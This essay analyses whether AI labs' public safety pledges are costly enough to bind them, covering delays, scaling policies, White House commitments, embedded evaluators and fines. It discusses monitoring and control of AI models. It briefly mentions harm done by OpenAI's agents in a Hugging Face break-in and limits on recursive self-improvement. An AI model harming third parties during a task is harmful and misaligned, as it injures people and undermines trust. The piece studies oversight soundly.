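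But the postponement reveals less than any other delay in 2026 about how OpenAI would treat a rival that held back. It does not oblige OpenAI to slow any of its work, and the company can go to the market whenever conditions improve. A company with disappointing growth and widening losses also has good reason to wait for a better price. Altman ruled out an offering for less than four months of 2026, so the commitment was very small.

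### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's announcement of November 30 comes closest to a chosen sacrifice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for AI laws and steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes the delay's two aims: to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and to improve its alignment. The delay does not affect models already available to customers.

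Unlike OpenAI in August, Anthropic was not reacting to an accident. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. By delaying a training run rather than a release, Anthropic also risked its place in the race, which is what a rival cares about most.

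Most of the delay was still a promise when Amodei announced it. If the run was due to start on, say, November 20 and now starts on January 1, Anthropic had waited ten days of the six weeks when the essay was published. It could still have started the run in early December and avoided the rest of the cost, though with some embarrassment.

A lab also sets its own training schedule, so if it falls behind, it can announce the delay as a precaution. Training runs of this size depend on new data centers, finished code and good results from smaller experiments, any of which may be late. Nothing in Anthropic's announcement points to such a problem, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

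Anthropic's staffing changes make it more likely that the company paused for safety and wasn't merely running late. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards for an indefinite period. It was also moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. A lab that was merely late would want those people to stay where they were and catch up. Reassigning them takes effort away from building models, but Anthropic can move them back, so it is better evidence of what the company wanted in November than of what it will do in March.

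Amodei's theory of how safety practices spread makes it harder to estimate how much a lab loses by delaying. The essay says that many recruits have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Both claims can be true, but a delay, like safety spending, may then help a lab recover some of what it loses, and an opportunist that wanted the same recruits might delay as well.

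### The jump in Anthropic's shares

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened on the day of the announcement. That is a gain of $70 billion for every $1 trillion a company is worth, far more than any plausible loss from six weeks without a new model. If the delay caused the rise, it made Anthropic's shareholders richer and was not a costly signal, because an opportunist would also wait six weeks for such a reward.

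One opening price is a weak basis for that conclusion. Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks, too short a time to know how much they move on an ordinary day. To measure the announcement's effect, one would have to subtract the rest of the market's movement that morning and then check whether the gain lasted. Investors also had other news to react to, including rumors over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Some experts thought the rumors overblown, but investors may have taken them as a sign that Anthropic's models were even better than they had believed. Amodei's essay also proposed laws that would apply to Anthropic's competitors, and investors may have liked those more than the delay.

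If the delay did push up Anthropic's share price, investors may have reasoned that a safer model would bring fewer lawsuits, or that a company confident enough to wait must have a comfortable lead. Neither belief makes Anthropic more cooperative. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, not how much ground it has lost to its rivals, so Anthropic could be worth more and still be six weeks further behind than it would have been without the delay.

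For the delay to tie Anthropic's hands, investors would also have to reverse the rise if the company broke its word by resuming early. The rise shows at most that they did not mind the wait. They might have been just as pleased to hear in December that the security work had gone well and training had begun.

### Fourteen days or ninety

As a second step, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. This is meant as a first step toward limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors, eventually without human help. Amodei wants the law to impose a similar waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen.

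This rule addresses a weakness of withheld releases by covering what a lab does with a new model internally. But it is still a promise, and Anthropic could easily drop it, because Amodei calls it an experiment and ending an experiment doesn't obviously break a promise. Anthropic also decides which models count as advancing the frontier and which research counts as aiming at new capabilities.

How much the wait costs depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. During the wait, researchers can still use the previous model. If the new one would let them work *g* times as fast, a wait of *w* days sets them back by

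*w* × (1 − 1/*g*)

days of work at the new, faster speed. The table gives the setback for three invented values of *g*.

| How much faster research goes with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Five times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

If each new model speeds up research only a little, Anthropic's rule sets its research back a couple of days per model. The setback may be even smaller, because the 14 days may partly overlap with testing that Anthropic would have done anyway before relying on the model. The setback grows as models get better at research, which is also when the rule would matter most.

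In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the offer absurdly small. He supposes that, once AI starts to build its own successors, six more generations of Claude would pass before Anthropic could no longer stop them. Six 14-day waits would then postpone catastrophe by 84 days. He calls this optimistic because it assumes six generations and no progress during the waits. If researchers kept working with the previous model at half the new speed, the delay would be only 42 days.

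Amodei's best reply, which Lotz quotes, is that a six-week delay is "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months means three, Anthropic has risked nearly half of a typical lead. By the same measure, a single 14-day wait risks about 15 percent of it, and less if the previous model is nearly as useful. The wait would matter more if AI shortened the time between generations. A lab that could train a new model every two weeks would move at half its normal pace if it had to wait another two weeks before using each one.

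Häggström asks how much time the world gains, and neither six weeks nor 84 days is much if the danger is as great as Häggström believes. Amodei instead compares the delay with the distance between competitors, which determines how much a lab sacrifices by waiting. A rival can therefore learn something from a delay that is far too short to make AI safe. The six-week delay may be long enough for that, if Anthropic completes it. The 14-day rule probably does not yet impose enough delay, because an opportunist could accept a setback of two or three days per model without much regret.

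Häggström also objects that Amodei wants the longer wait but will not adopt it without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. He considers this morally indefensible, because anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. The bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz took opposite sides in a wider version of this debate, over whether labs should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness".

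Anthropic's refusal to wait 60 days alone is an ambiguous clue to its type. A cooperative lab could sincerely offer to wait 14 days by itself and 60 to 90 days together with other labs. An opportunist would make the same offer in the hope that a law would slow its competitors more than itself. The 14-day wait is the only part of the offer that does not depend on anyone else, and it will not begin until Anthropic has trained another frontier model.

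## Do public safety pledges tie a lab's hands?

Anthropic's 14-day wait depends on the company's word, and so do most of the safety promises that AI labs have made since 2018. A promise ties a lab's hands only if it is clear enough for people to agree on whether the lab has broken it, outsiders can see when the lab breaks it, and the penalty they then impose is larger than what the lab gains by breaking it.

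Vague wording and secrecy both weaken a penalty. Let *v* be the chance that outsiders find out what the lab did, *c* the chance that they then agree it broke its promise, and *K* the penalty if they do. The lab expects to pay

*v* × *c* × *K*

In Case 1 of the two-lab game, a penalty of just over 6 was enough to keep the opportunist honest because the penalty was certain. If outsiders have a 50% chance of finding out and a 50% chance of agreeing about what they find, the penalty has to exceed 24.

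### What the labs promised

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the boldest promise. OpenAI pledged to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. The Charter defines such intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

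Nobody can measure a rival's chance of success, so the threshold is less precise than it sounds. OpenAI also decides which projects are value-aligned, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. Anthropic could believe that it met the description and have no way to prove it. The promise would also require OpenAI to give up the whole race, so a rival has good reason to doubt that OpenAI would honor it.

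In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The companies promised to test models before release, protect unreleased model weights, let outsiders report flaws, and publish reports on the abilities and limits of significant new models. They also promised to "prioritize" research on AI's risks to society. Anyone can check whether a company has published a report, but it's hard to say what would count as failing to prioritize research. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and none of them required a company to stop.

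The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Four more companies signed later.

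The Seoul deadline was clear, and anyone could check online which companies missed it. The promise to stop is much weaker because each company writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests itself, and may withhold commercially sensitive details. A rival would probably learn that a lab had crossed its own threshold only if the lab or one of its employees disclosed it.

Anthropic had already published a policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, modeled on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous microbes, and set safeguards for each level of capability. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training or delay deployment if its models became more capable before the matching safeguards were ready. This was the closest any lab came to the textbook tied-hands signal.

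Even this policy had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version added a broader exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own, on the grounds that doing so would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act.

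OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company "may adjust" its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment, check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

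### The Accord of September 2026

The newest pledge has the most powerful witness. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

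- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking into systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. A company could therefore keep a damning report secret.

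The original text also had no deadlines, but on December 3 the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The wording on board committees is softer still. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January.

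These dates make part of the Accord clear and easy to check. But an auditor's fee is trivial to companies of this size, so an opportunist would meet the December deadline as readily as a cooperative lab. Rivals would therefore learn less from a lab that met the deadline than from one that missed it.

The Accord's bigger limitation as a signal of restraint is that none of its four layers requires a company to slow down, so a lab could comply in full and race as fast as before. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the text states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This wording describes separate duties rather than a bargain between rivals. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.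 Amodei signed but told reporters that the Accord was only "a start".

The Accord does include a concrete promise to use external auditors, which labs had long avoided making. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what labs do about safety, once listed "anything concrete" on using external auditors among the good commitments that no lab had made. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If they compare their auditors' findings at those meetings, they might see each other's breaches even when the public can't.

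An earlier agreement shows why publication matters. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the government and the leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models but kept the text private. The participating companies may be able to hold one another to it, but customers, investors and smaller labs cannot punish a company for breaking rules they have never read.

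### Promises that depend on rivals

A lab can include an exit clause in good faith. Many cooperative labs would not stop while a reckless competitor went ahead, so a conditional promise describes their intentions exactly, while an unconditional promise to stop would be false. Fortune (2026) reports experts' view that no company can credibly slow down on its own. Labs want neutral rules, backed by governments, that apply to every company at once and allow others to verify a slowdown.

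The trouble is that an opportunist finds a conditional promise cheaper too. In Case 2 of the two-lab game, the opportunist earned 12 by racing openly, 10 by keeping a promise and 16 by breaking one, and any penalty above 4 kept it from promising. Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance that some competitor gives it an excuse to use its exit clause without penalty. With a penalty of 5, promising is worth

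0.3 × 16 + 0.7 × 11 = 12.5

to the opportunist, so it promises after all. The penalty has to rise above about 5.7 to keep it out.

If the chance of an excuse is more than one in three, no penalty is large enough to deter the opportunist. It can promise, cheat whenever it has an excuse, and behave well otherwise, which earns it more than 12 on average without incurring the penalty. A lab with four competitors would pass that threshold if each had an independent 10 percent chance of doing something the lab could cite as an excuse, since the chance that at least one would is 34 percent.

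A conditional promise also gives rivals less to rely on because other companies' actions can void it. If OpenAI and Anthropic each promise to keep their safeguards unless a competitor drops its own, a third lab can release them both by dropping its safeguards. Both could then drop theirs without acting in bad faith, and each could truthfully blame the third lab.

AI Lab Watch recommends that when a step would be burdensome and ineffective for one lab alone, the lab should promise to take it if assured that all the others will, and explain what would count as assurance. The lab keeps racing until it has that assurance, so the promise may never take effect. OpenAI's clause instead keeps its safeguards in place until a competitor does something specific. This kind of promise protects a rival more, provided that the lab has to show that the exception applies.

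OpenAI's duty to announce any adjustment strengthens the clause. OpenAI can still leave the pledge, but it can't do so secretly without breaking its word. The clause would be even stronger if someone outside OpenAI had to confirm that the other developer's system was dangerous and poorly protected.

Labs can also support a collective slowdown without promising anything themselves. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Calling for a rule is cheap talk unless the caller would lose something by opposing the rule later. An opportunistic lab could support the petition if it expected that no framework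 would be adopted or that it could evade one.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI's promise of computing power shows that a pledge can include a seemingly clear number and still be open to dispute. In July 2023 the company set up a team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It said that over four years it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to this work.

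Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that the team never received anything close to that share. People familiar with the team's work said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had struggled to get computing power.

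OpenAI could argue that it has not reneged, because the four years do not end until July 2027. The promise was also for 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If that power tripled every year, to use an invented figure, the promised amount would be only about 2 percent of the total two years later. In August 2024, after five senators asked whether OpenAI would honor the promise, Altman replied that it was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. Those efforts covered far more kinds of work than the research the team had been set up to do.

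Outsiders found out only because insiders talked, about ten months after the promise. OpenAI had made talking risky. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. These agreements weaken every other promise a lab makes, because its staff are often the only people who can see a breach. AI Lab Watch's list of missing commitments included a promise never to use such agreements.

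### Late reports and missed deadlines

Breaches are easier to see when a company has promised to publish something. The table shows four releases from 2025.

| Product | Released | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2 | February 25 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | Mid-April |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 |

Each company had a defense. Google described its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental, although the public could already use the model. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 did not need its own report because it was not a frontier model. xAI had not joined the 2023 White House commitments, and the Seoul commitments required openness in general terms rather than a report on the day of release. Because words like "significant" and "frontier" are imprecise, the companies could dispute their critics' claims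 that they had broken a promise.

The delays still mattered because a report that appears three weeks after a release cannot help anyone decide whether the release is safe, and by then a rival has already had to respond to the new model. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments. Rivals do notice when a report is missing. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic openly criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 without one.

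The failures to meet the Seoul deadline were clearer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks in March 2025, the month after the Paris summit. All 12 were among the 20 signatories, so the other eight had none. xAI was one of the 12, but its framework was a draft that applied only to future models. It promised a final version within three months, missed that date too, and published it in August.

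A rival can learn something from a missed deadline of this kind, even if the framework would have been weak. Writing a document takes an AI company very little effort, so a lab that will not do it on time is unlikely to give up a training run. Publishing on time does not show that a lab would give one up, because an opportunist can easily publish a document too.

### Scoring the White House commitments

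The most systematic check on any of these pledges is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. They turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was a little over 50 percent. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average score of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero there, so the other five averaged about 54 percent.

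A company that scored zero may still have excellent security for its weights, because Wang and colleagues could score only what companies disclosed, and companies may withhold details partly to avoid helping thieves. But a rival reading the same public record can't tell whether the weights are protected either. If a company that kept its promise and one that broke it both say nothing, the promise can't reveal their types or expose them to a penalty.

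OpenAI's score of 83 percent shows that it did much of what it had promised in 2023, or at least disclosed more of it than other labs did. But most of those promises concerned testing, reporting and research rather than slowing down, so a lab could score that high and still intend to exploit any rival that holds back. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies that promise future action also disclose, in a form others can verify, how they are carrying it out.

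### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the central promise of the first (Perrigo 2026, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Time). Since 2023, Anthropic had promised not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It now promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

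Anthropic gave several reasons. It wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, that "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would set the pace. Tests had also given unclear results about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. And some safeguards the old policy would have required for more capable models, such as security against the best-equipped state hackers, might be more than any single company could achieve.

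The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and to grade its own progress in public. It described the goals as targets rather than firm commitments. AI Lab Watch had recommended that labs distinguish plans from binding commitments. By that standard, the new policy is more honest than one Anthropic did not intend to follow.

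Critics could answer that Anthropic knew in 2023 that its rivals might not pause, and that a promise to pause was valuable mainly because it would hold even when pausing hurt the company. The timing adds to this suspicion, because Anthropic withdrew the promise as it was getting closer to requiring a pause. Earlier that month, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 and acknowledged that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research.

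Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, gave Time a less accusing interpretation. He thought Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He praised the emphasis on openness but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Losing a sharp threshold also makes the pledge harder for a rival to check. A rival could check whether Anthropic stopped at a fixed line, but a pledge to stop if Anthropic is ahead and the risk is significant depends on two judgments that Anthropic's leaders make.

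The new condition has one attraction for a rival, since it applies when Anthropic is in the lead, which is when the rival would gain most from a delay. Anthropic's postponed training run in November fits the spirit of this condition. But the old promise would also have applied when Anthropic was behind, and a rival can no longer count on a delay in that case.

### Open revision and quiet breach

Anthropic announced that it was changing its promise, whereas OpenAI withheld computing power from Leike's team without announcing it. This difference matters practically as well as morally to a rival deciding whether to rely on a lab's word.

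In Martin's model, if lab B would lose twice as much from being cheated as it would gain from cooperation, it should cooperate only if the chance that lab A is reliable exceeds two-thirds. Suppose that A always announces when it is withdrawing a promise, and that this warning lets B resume its own work early enough to cut its loss to half of its gain from cooperation. The chance then has to exceed only one-third. A lab that revises its promises openly is therefore safer to cooperate with than one that breaks them quietly, even if it withdraws them just as often.

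This advantage depends on how much warning B gets. A lab that announces a change on the day it restarts a training run gives its rivals very little time to respond. And if a lab can withdraw a promise without penalty whenever the promise is about to bind, the promise is cheap talk, even if the lab withdraws it openly.

Some changes are public but easy to miss. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, so that it no longer required protection against some employees who might try to steal a model's weights. About a week later it applied that level to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic did little to draw attention to the change, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had to point out what it meant. A rival that wants to rely on a lab's policy therefore has to compare each new version with the last, line by line.

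An open revision should also affect how rivals judge the lab's next promise. The survey evidence suggests that people believe a government less after it departs from a commitment, though they may still work with it. A rival could reasonably conclude that Anthropic will be honest about its policies but will change them under competitive pressure.

### How much has reneging cost?

None of these companies paid a penalty large enough to show up in its later fundraising or contracts.

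| What the company did | What it received later |
|---|---|
| OpenAI failed to give its safety team the promised computing power | $6.6 billion from investors in October 2024, at a valuation of $157 billion |
| xAI missed its deadline for a final safety framework and released Grok 4 without a report | A Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and $20 billion from investors in January 2026 |
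| Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause | $81 billion from its share offering in November 2026 |

OpenAI's valuation nearly doubled between early 2024 and October of that year. ChatGPT's weekly users doubled to 200 million between November 2023 and August 2024. The Pentagon announced xAI's contract five days after the company released Grok 4, along with similar contracts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic revised its policy in the first quarter of 2026, and its revenue more than doubled from that quarter to the next.

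These figures do not rule out penalties, because each company might have raised even more if it had kept its word. A penalty of 1 percent of OpenAI's value in October 2024 would have been about $1.6 billion, and nobody could have detected it amid such rapid growth. Customers also care about things other than safety promises, especially how good the models are.

Another dispute makes Anthropic's case harder to interpret. In the same week that it revised its scaling policy, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, while a surge of downloads made Claude the most popular free app in Apple's American store. Customers who might have been angry about the policy change were also hearing that Anthropic had stood up for its principles. The government punished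 Anthropic for keeping one commitment, not for dropping another, so an audience cost can also push a lab away from restraint.

Employees have imposed the clearest penalty. OpenAI lost Leike to a direct competitor within weeks, and others who worked on safety left around the same time. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. Pay, projects and colleagues presumably explain much of that, so it is only weak evidence of a penalty for broken promises. Still, staff are well placed to impose one, because they can see breaches that customers can't and losing a leading researcher hurts a lab immediately. The 1,200 people who signed the petition on pacing have at least told their employers publicly what they care about.

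Officials have done less. The senators sent questions and the British lawmakers sent a letter, but neither group imposed a penalty. Duball reports that lawsuits are a growing risk for AI companies, and OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, but that suit concerns the harm its agents did rather than a broken pledge. A lab that abandoned a promise but harmed nobody would give such plaintiffs little to sue over. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the race itself will reduce the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) also warns against ending up with a decade of voluntary commitments and "no enforceable accountability".

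A list of broken promises makes audience costs look weaker than they are, because promises kept to avoid embarrassment don't make news. Anthropic did apply its third safety level to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could not rule out that the model needed it, and added safeguards against biological weapons. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was partly required by its Preparedness Framework. But both labs had reasons of their own to act, and the delay or expense was small compared with what they would lose by abandoning a frontier model.

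The penalty for breaking a public safety pledge seems large enough to make labs publish documents, add safeguards and explain themselves, but too small to make them stop competing at the frontier. No lab has yet permanently stopped developing a frontier model because a voluntary pledge required it. When stopping began to look like a real possibility for Anthropic, it changed its pledge, and investors, customers and officials did not prevent the change.

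## What could make a pledge expensive to break?

Labs and governments can raise the expected penalty for breaking a pledge by making breaches easier to detect or by making the penalty itself larger. In Case 1 of the two-lab game, the penalty had to exceed 24 when outsiders had a 50 percent chance of discovering a breach and a 50 percent chance of agreeing that it was one. If better monitoring raised the first chance to 90 percent and clearer wording raised the second to 80 percent, a penalty of about 8.4 would be enough. Monitoring gives customers, officials and rivals the evidence they need to penalize a breach, but they still have to impose the penalty themselves.

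### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Anthropic made the strongest promise about detecting broken pledges. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process and finished models. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise to pace development, which means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up.

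Evaluators need to be inside the company because much of what a rival wants to know about happens long before a release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Such tests could also be slow to reveal that a lab has broken a promise to postpone a training run, since the lab may have nothing to show outsiders for months.

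Anthropic began to carry out its promise on October 15. A team from METR now has employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR's team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

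*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had already argued in September that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

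Evaluators' lack of authority hinders enforcement more than detection. If Anthropic threw METR out, its rivals would soon hear of it and could draw their own conclusions. The social ties are more troubling because people tend to interpret their friends' conduct generously, so an evaluator is less likely to call an ambiguous act a breach.

OpenAI has only partly matched Anthropic's promise. Altman pledged employee-like access on September 12, and on November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their terms are narrower than the pledge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers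 worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. Under the Apollo publication rules that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

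These rules would matter in a case like OpenAI's 20 percent promise, which outsiders learned about from staff. If a researcher told Apollo today that a safety team was not getting its promised chips, Apollo could publish that only with OpenAI's confirmation or the company's own records. The fixed terms are also a weakness, because OpenAI can let a six-week or four-month pilot lapse without breaking its word to the evaluators. Anthropic promised ongoing access, so ending it would be a visible breach. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

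Google, Meta and xAI promised in the White House Accord to use outside auditors or evaluators, but they can keep that promise without giving those outsiders anything like an employee's access.

### Fines and lawsuits

Four bodies of law already attach penalties to what labs publish, sign or tell investors.

| Law | Who can bring a case | What triggers a penalty | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | Breaking the lab's own published safety framework, misstating its compliance, or failing to report an incident | $1 million per violation |
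| California's Unfair Competition Law | The attorney general and some local prosecutors | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | $2,500 per violation, plus repayment of improper gains |
| The EU's AI Act | The European Commission | Breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | False or misleading statements that matter to investors | For a false prospectus, investors' losses up to the price they paid |

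SB 53 is the closest thing to a law against breaking a safety pledge. Since January 2026 it has required large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, and California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a fine for developers that don't follow their own. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was before the legislature. Anthropic took in $1 million about every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. A court might find many violations, but even 100 maximum fines would total $100 million, the hypothetical value of a one-week lead in the earlier example of a delayed release.

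A lab can also avoid the fine by openly revising its framework instead of quietly breaching it. SB 53 requires the lab to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A lab can also promise less to begin with. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that in May 2026 the company published a second, narrower safety framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code. This document omits the Preparedness Framework's promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical danger level. It also says that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, and it mostly covers models released externally. A rival therefore has to check which of a lab's documents the fine applies to.

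The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under the safety and security chapter, a company may continue developing or selling a model only if it finds the risks acceptable by criteria it has set in advance. Breaking the code is not itself an offense, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A signatory that ignores the code loses that defense, and the Commission considers a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

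Under these fines, a company that earned $46 billion in a year, the pace of Anthropic's second quarter, could owe about $1.4 billion. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026 under the Act's timetable. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and losing European customers might cost more than the fine. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a cautious lab exposes itself to more penalties than a lax one.

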